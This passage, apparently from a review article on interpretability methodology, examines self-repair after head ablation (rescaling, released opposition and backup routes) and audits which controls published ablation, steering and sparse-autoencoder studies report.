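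One cause involves no other route at all. Before computing its scores, a model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no other component changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Bigl(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Bigr)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

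If the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2 per cent rescaling has restored 38 per cent of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that, across many layers, normalisation offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

A similar effect occurs inside attention. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so lowering one token's weight raises the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* shows that if the other tokens carry similar information, the output barely changes and the gradient with respect to the attention score is close to zero. A gradient-based search could overlook such a token.

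Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally oppose the ablated head. If a head adds 1 to the score and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. Attention heads can do the same. In GPT-2 Small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair after name-mover ablation to two heads that normally lower the predicted name's score.

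### Telling a second route from its imitations

Only a backup that supplies the answer is a second route. The made-up cases below show how to distinguish such a backup from released opposition and rescaling. In each, the main component adds 1 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3.

- **Second route:** a later component normally adds nothing, and adds 0.7 after the removal.
- **Released opposition:** a later component normally subtracts 0.7, and subtracts nothing after the removal.
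- **Rescaling:** the other components add 7, which normalisation multiplies by 1.1 after the removal. The later component under test adds nothing at any point.

| Intervention | Second route | Released opposition | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| Remove the main component | 0.7 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Also freeze the later component at its normal output | 0 | −0.7 | 7.7 |
| Also remove the later component | 0 | 0 | 7.7 |
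| Also freeze normalisation | 0.7 | 0 | 7 |

Each of the last three rows adds one change to the second row. Freezing normalisation cancels the repair only in the rescaling case. Freezing the later component cancels it in both of the other cases, so this test can confirm that the component is responsible for the repair but not that it supplies the answer. Showing that requires a paired ablation, which removes both components. Removing the later component as well causes a further drop of 0.7 if it is a second route, and no further drop if it has only stopped opposing the answer.

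Some researchers instead compare the damage from ablating two components together with the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. This comparison can't distinguish the first two cases, because the joint damage exceeds the sum by 0.7 in both. For the second route, the joint damage is 1 and the separate damages are 0.3 and 0. For released opposition, the joint damage is 0.3 and the separate damages are 0.3 and −0.7, where the negative value means that removing the opposing component alone helps.

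Removing several layers together can also raise the loss by less than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. *Accordion* (2026) studies a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of three neighbouring layers together raised the loss by 8.07 thousandths of a nat per token, while the increases from removing them one at a time summed to 24.65. The paper cautions that this difference isn't enough by itself to identify compensation. It could arise, for example, if the layers work in series and removing any one of them disables the others.

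*Conditional Co-Ablation* applied most of these tests to GPT-2 Small. Removing the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. With the name movers gone, freezing the backup heads at their normal outputs caused a further drop of 0.57 points. Rescaling was not the main cause, because the backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance when the researchers fixed the normalisation. These heads also made a positive contribution after the ablation, so they did more than stop opposing the answer.

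The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result either. The researchers picked 16 other sets of three heads that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. They ranked the remaining heads by how much more each mattered after the removal. A true backup head outranked a non-backup head about 94 per cent of the time when the name movers were removed, but only 40 per cent of the time when the matched sets were removed, slightly worse than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise found that compensation in a vision model depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

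### Self-repair in larger and newer models

GPT-2 Small may give an exaggerated picture of how much models repair themselves. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured repair on the same task in six Pythia models, which share their training data and differ in size. Their accounting splits the loss exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and $H$ is the loss that reaches the output. The difference between them has three parts: released opposition from copy-suppression heads ($R$), the net change in all other components ($B$), and the effect of normalisation ($N$). In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads produced 0.97 points of repair, of which 0.51 came from other components, 0.32 from released opposition, and about 0.14 from normalisation.

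Gupta's team compared the Pythia models by estimating how much each would recover from the same loss of 0.5 points of direct contribution. The model with 410 million parameters recovered slightly more than it lost, while the one with 12 billion recovered about a quarter. Released opposition accounted for much of the difference. It restored 73 per cent of the loss in the smallest model but only a little over 10 per cent in the largest, which had less opposition to release. The other attention heads also compensated less in the larger models.

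A second route may exist even when the net response is small, because $B$ sums changes that may cancel. Gupta and colleagues held selected responsive heads at their normal outputs and found that these heads' responses had been protecting the answer at every model size.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved their activations in steps from the normal value towards the value on a matched statement with the opposite answer. A later component's contribution followed a line:

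$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons have their normal value, at 0 they no longer distinguish true from false, and at −1 they have the opposite statement's value. The response of a backup that switches on only after a loss should stay flat and then rise, whereas a straight line suggests a coupling that is always present. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten name-completion heads the intervention could reach followed the straight-line pattern, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues therefore describe the backup behaviour there as the release of an existing coupling.

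The line is good evidence against a sudden switch, but a negative slope is compatible with a second route. If $\text{own} = 1.5$ and $\gamma = -1$, the component adds 0.5 normally and 1.5 once the main signal is gone, so it supports the right answer on its own. If $\text{own} = 0$, it goes from −1 to 0, so it only stops opposing the right answer. The intercept therefore matters more than the slope for a bypass claim. The positive contribution of GPT-2 Small's backup heads looks more like the first case, although *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured direct contributions and Ahmad's team measured total effects.

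Ahmad's team also found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response they audited, far less than the roughly 30 per cent reported by Rushing and Nanda. The different interventions may explain much of the gap, since ablating a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, while changing one or two neurons to another natural value doesn't necessarily do so.

Components often oppose each other even without an edit. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and that this correction grows with the previous layer's output. Ablating a layer should therefore weaken the next layer's correction, which could look like compensation. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

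### Comparing self-repair with a recovery search

Later layers react to a clamp immediately, so the clamped model's answer already includes any self-repair they provide. A valid flip is a case where that repair wasn't enough to stop the answer from changing, and a recovery search starts from these cases. On name completion, the search by Cui and colleagues restored the right name in all 37 valid flips. We can't compare this directly with McGrath's 70 per cent, which is a share of a lost score, not a count of restored answers.

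Researchers could measure the effects of self-repair and the search on one scale by adding a run that keeps the clamp on but freezes all later components and the normalisation at their normal values. Suppose the unedited model prefers "Sacramento" by 4 points, this frozen run gives −4, the ordinary clamped model gives −2, and the search brings the preference back to 4. Self-repair has then restored 2 of the 8 lost points, and the search the other 6.

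Unaided recovery can also come later, while the model is writing. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used SAE features to push models off topic and kept pushing throughout. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted and returned to the topic 3.8 per cent of the time. Zeroing 26 features associated with this behaviour reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25 per cent. Sustained steering is closer to a clamp experiment than head ablation is. The low recovery rate suggests that such recoveries would explain few of the successes of a search that works nearly every time.

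It is more useful to test whether the search and self-repair restore the answer by the same route. A variant of the earlier name-completion test can do this by freezing the heads that respond to the clamp at their outputs from the clamped run, then reapplying the search's perturbation. If the answer no longer returns, the search and self-repair depend on the same heads. That would count against simple injection, because a vector that writes the name directly into the output would work without those heads. It would also make a purely dormant route less likely, especially for GPT-2 Small's backup heads, which Rushing and Nanda observed copying names in other text without any ablation.

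Agreement would not rule out indirect reversal. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the state that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names too, so both groups seem to respond to a shared signal. If the edit clamps a feature in that signal, a search may succeed by re-creating the signal for the backup heads. But if the edit removes only the name movers' output, recovery through the same backup heads is a bypass. Agreement is therefore the strongest evidence for a bypass when the backup heads don't depend on whatever the edit removed.

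If the answer still returns with those heads frozen, the search has found a route that self-repair doesn't use, and the unedited model may never use it either. Some caution is needed even when the search and self-repair share a route. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablation can put a model in a state that no input would produce, so some self-repair may itself be a side effect of the edit.

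## Which controls published studies report

The controls described so far come from separate lines of research, and few studies combine them. No published audit or checklist appears to cover which controls intervention studies use, although several audits address related questions.

### Existing audits

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether ten interpretability papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section on those assumptions. Five papers supported a causal claim with a validation measure, such as faithfulness or the size of an ablation effect, without separating the measure from the assumptions the claim needs. Papers often don't state the assumption that a patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel route, which is the issue in the dispute over subspace patching. A follow-up on 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but its coders read only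 titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found one in the main text.

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, audited five papers that switch off a single SAE feature and measure the effect. None states the token at which it measured the effect. Researchers usually choose the token where the feature is strongest, but that token depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs from one starting point, so that their features corresponded. In Gemma 2 2B, only 13.9 per cent of features were strongest at the same token in two of these SAEs. Measuring at shared tokens removed nearly all of the apparent difference between the SAEs in how much each feature mattered. Checking a recovery with a second SAE has the same problem unless both readings come from the same token.

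In the neighbouring field of models that process tables, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined 25 comparisons from nine studies. Most of the controls did not isolate the claimed effect.

### A sample of eight studies

The table below gives only a rough indication of which controls published studies report. It covers eight papers that edit a model's internals, one from November 2025 and seven from June to October 2026. They came from a list of known studies and from preprint searches that used terms related to controls, so the sample favours papers that report controls. A blank cell doesn't prove that a study lacked the control.

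Six of the eight papers edit learned features. Cui and colleagues clamp features and search for recoveries. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, remove features that a language model uses for tasks such as copying. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, remove features linked to a truth probe. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether features affect the words they are associated with. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) changes labelled groups of features in factual questions, including one about the capital of the state containing a given place. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, suppresses features in an image classifier. The other two papers use different edits. *When Do Attention-Head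 Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ablates attention heads in GPT-2 Small, and Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, add steering vectors to larger models.

| Study | Date | Random features or heads | Side effects | SAE reconstruction baseline | Random directions | Orthogonality and Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* | Nov 2025 | Yes | | | | |
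| Cui and colleagues | Jun 2026 | | | | | Yes |
| Sharma | Jun 2026 | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Hoang and colleagues | Jul 2026 | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Luo and colleagues | Aug 2026 | | Yes | | Yes | |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Sep 2026 | Yes | Yes | | | |
| *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* | Oct 2026 | Yes | Yes | | | |
| *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* | Oct 2026 | Yes | Yes | | | |

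We found neither whole-state patching as a baseline nor a negative control for injection in these eight papers. Elsewhere, Tanyel and Ayvaz compare learned patches with whole-state patching, and several unlearning studies test for injection.

Most of these controls test whether an edit was specific, meaning it affected the behaviour more than an arbitrary edit would and left other behaviours alone. Only the last column of the table addresses whether a recovery was a reversal. That question doesn't arise in studies that only ablate features, because they have no recovery to explain.

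### Random features matched to the edited ones

Six of the eight studies compare the chosen features or heads with random ones, but they differ in how closely the random ones match.

Hoang and colleagues looked for SAE features that stay active across many prompts for the same task, such as repeating the word that followed an earlier sequence. They ablated all of a task's features at once, on questions the model had answered correctly. They then repeated the ablation with 20 random sets of the same number of features, with similar activation frequency and average strength. In one case, ablating nine chosen features cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating the random sets left it at 93.6 per cent on average. In the weakest case, accuracy fell to 95.7 per cent with the chosen features and 98.3 per cent with random ones.

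Across four tasks and three kinds of SAE, ablating the random sets lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 7.9 percentage points. Without this control, a study would wrongly attribute that drop to the chosen features. The published p-values for the random sets seem to test only whether random ablation lowers accuracy at all, not whether ablating the chosen features lowers it more. The chosen features still clearly have a larger effect, because in all 12 comparisons accuracy after ablating them was at least four standard deviations below the random average.

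Matching on activity matters because most SAE features are inactive on any given token, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. The experiment by Tiwari and colleagues shows how inactive features can weaken a control. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions incorrectly, then ranked SAE features by how closely their decoder directions aligned with a truthfulness probe. They also ranked features by using gradients to measure how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings, so the team used longer lists to build equal sets of 16.

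| Features ablated | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13.0% |
| High in the probe ranking only | 6.1% |
| Random | 1.0% |

The first two rows support the main conclusion, that a probe can rely on features that have little effect on the model's answers. The random row is less informative because its features matched the others only in number. Removing them barely changed the model's next-word distribution, so many of them were probably inactive. When Tiwari's team chose features by a method that took activity into account, removing 16 of them changed 17.6 per cent of answers. Random features matched on activity would have been a harder test.

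*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses controls matched on activity. For each feature, it finds the next word whose frequency rises most, relative to its usual rate, when the feature is active. It then ablates the feature and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting that word in particular. The test supported 45 per cent of the features with strong associations and only 0.5 per cent of the matched controls, so false alarms were rare. More than half of the features with an apparently clear meaning failed to show the matching effect, although other features may have compensated for some of them.

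Other kinds of matching help when an edit covers several layers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses random sets with the same number of features in each layer as the chosen set. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compares chosen heads with random heads and with heads from the same layer, using data that was not used to choose them. On a copying task, five chosen heads had larger effects than both kinds of control, but the evidence that they were specific to that task was not robust.

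### Tests for side effects

Four of the studies check what else the edit changed. Tiwari and colleagues confirm that the edited model still answers "True" or "False" every time, which rules out garbled output but little else. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measures the loss on unrelated words, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* adds a second task.

Luo and colleagues ran the most revealing check, on a steering vector meant to make models correct a mistaken user. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. They tested two models with two scoring methods. Steering raised the score for correcting the wrong user in all four combinations, but in three of them it also made the model less likely to agree with a user who was right. The vector may therefore have made the models more contrary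 instead of more accurate, which testing only the prompts with a wrong user would not have revealed.

A similar pair of prompts would be useful in a recovery test. If a search finds a perturbation that restores an answer under a refusal clamp, researchers could apply it to a prompt that the unedited model refuses. If the model no longer refuses that prompt either, the perturbation has probably switched off refusal in general rather than restored the original behaviour.

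### The SAE's own reconstruction error

Hoang et al. and Sharma also run the model on the SAE's reconstruction with no feature removed. They compare the edited run with this baseline so that they don't count reconstruction error as an effect of the feature. Sharma's SAE explained 99.8 per cent of the variance, but even a small error can matter if it falls along a direction the classifier uses.

Adding the SAE remainder back makes the baseline unnecessary. Cui's team does this, and so does Hoang's team in the ablations with 20 random sets. Keeping the remainder is also useful in recovery tests because, if an edit discards it, a search may restore the behaviour by rebuilding information unrelated to the clamped features, which a researcher could mistake for a bypass.

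### Random directions

According to Luo and colleagues, the standard evidence that a steering vector is specific is a comparison with random directions of equal length. Several studies discussed earlier also use random directions as controls, including *From Behavior to Mechanism* and the work on refusal cones by Wollschläger's team.

To find out how much this control can show, Luo's team steered Qwen3-14B with 960 directions other than the real vector. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so the team scaled each one until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. A third of the directions were purely random and nearly perpendicular to the real vector. None of these matched its effect, but on average they had about a quarter of it. Across all 960, directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector had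 73 per cent of its effect.

A vector can have a larger effect than random vectors of the same strength without being the only direction that works or the one the model uses. The measurements cover only one behaviour at one layer of one model, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that hundreds of orthogonal vectors could make a small model write code.

Controls built from the same data as the real vector are stricter. The real vector averages the differences between pairs of contrasting examples, so Luo's team made a second set of 320 controls, each by reversing a random selection of the pairs. A quarter of these controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, so it failed the test by the team's preset standard. But all four had cosines above 0.8 with the real vector, so they were nearly copies of it. Luo and colleagues recommend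 publishing these cosines alongside the result.

### Detecting, steering and ablating

Researchers often validate a probe by checking that its direction detects the behaviour in new examples, then steering along the direction and checking that the behaviour changes. One proposal adds a third step: ablating the direction to see whether the behaviour weakens.

A made-up example shows why the first two steps aren't enough. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the first coordinate of a two-coordinate state. The probe's direction is $(0.28, 0.96)$, because its training examples also differed in formality, which affects the second coordinate. The probe detects the behaviour in similar examples. Steering also works, even though the direction is a poor match for what the model uses, because subtracting ten times the direction is a large push that lowers the first coordinate by 2.8. But for an informal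 prompt with the state $(2, 0)$, ablating the direction lowers the first coordinate only from 2 to 1.84, so the behaviour will probably continue.

*Many Are My Names* takes the opposite view and favours steering over ablation. If several features can each produce the same behaviour, removing one may change nothing, while strengthening any one of them can still make the behaviour appear. It concludes that ablation understates a feature's role.

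Both arguments are sound because the two tests support different claims. Successful steering shows that a direction can produce the behaviour, while successful ablation shows that the model relied on it at least in part. If ablation fails, the model may not use the direction, or it may have others with the same effect. Ablating the related features together can help distinguish these cases. A direction that passes all three steps is a good causal handle, but none of the steps tests whether it is a bottleneck.

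### Controls on the recovery itself

Only Cui's team reports an orthogonality constraint and a feature-map Jacobian. A search of preprints from 17 June 2026 onwards for later uses of the team's recovery protocol found only the original paper. There is no sign that the protocol was in common use by late 2026, but the search may have missed studies that use different terms, and few follow-up studies could have appeared within six months.

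Some of the specificity controls would be easy to adapt. In the probe experiment by Cui and colleagues, the recovery rate fell by 7 percentage points when the search had to avoid the clamped features' encoder directions. Researchers could repeat the search but have it avoid the encoder directions of matched random features instead. If recovery fell just as much, the original fall would not be evidence that the search had relied on the clamped features.

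The recovery test also needs checking. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* rates a test by how often it accepts candidates known to be empty and how often it accepts candidates known to be genuine. For recovery, researchers could build one small network with a second route to an answer and another without one. Even if a test worked well on language models, it could not tell a bypass from a reversal if it reported a bypass in both networks.

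### Matching the claim to the evidence

Even a well-controlled study can claim too much. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a February paper that shares only its short title with Lin and Liu's, argue that the evidence should be as strong as the causal claim. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three levels:

- **Association:** a feature is active when the model refuses.
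- **Intervention:** changing the feature changes how often the model refuses.
- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, the model would have answered if the feature had been different.

Ablation and patching provide evidence at the interventional level, but Joshi and colleagues place claims that a component is "necessary" or is "the" mechanism at the counterfactual level.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half used wording that a reader could take to mean more than the method had shown. The exact share is uncertain. An AI model made the main annotations under human supervision, and when seven models repeated the task with fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were correct.

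One part of the hierarchy fits neural networks less well than it fits medicine. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but a researcher can run a model on the same prompt with and without an edit. The researcher must still specify what stays fixed, a difficulty Joshi's team recognises. Later layers may compensate for an ablation, so the result depends on whether the experimenter holds those layers fixed or lets them change.

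Calling a recovery a bypass is also a claim about mechanism, so a successful search isn't enough to support it. Cui and colleagues write that a successful recovery shows that the model doesn't rely on a single internal route, but their evidence doesn't rule out indirect reversal or injection.

The conclusions a recovery rate can support also depend on how researchers ran the search. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that intervention studies usually report a single estimate, even if the experimenters monitored results during the test or steered it towards suspected failures. A team that tries several layers, size limits and feature sets until a search succeeds will overstate how easily the behaviour returns. Reporting every setting tried, or choosing the settings on separate prompts, would avoid this.

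Joshi's team also offers a checklist for authors that covers what they measured, which alternatives they have not ruled out and where the result applies.
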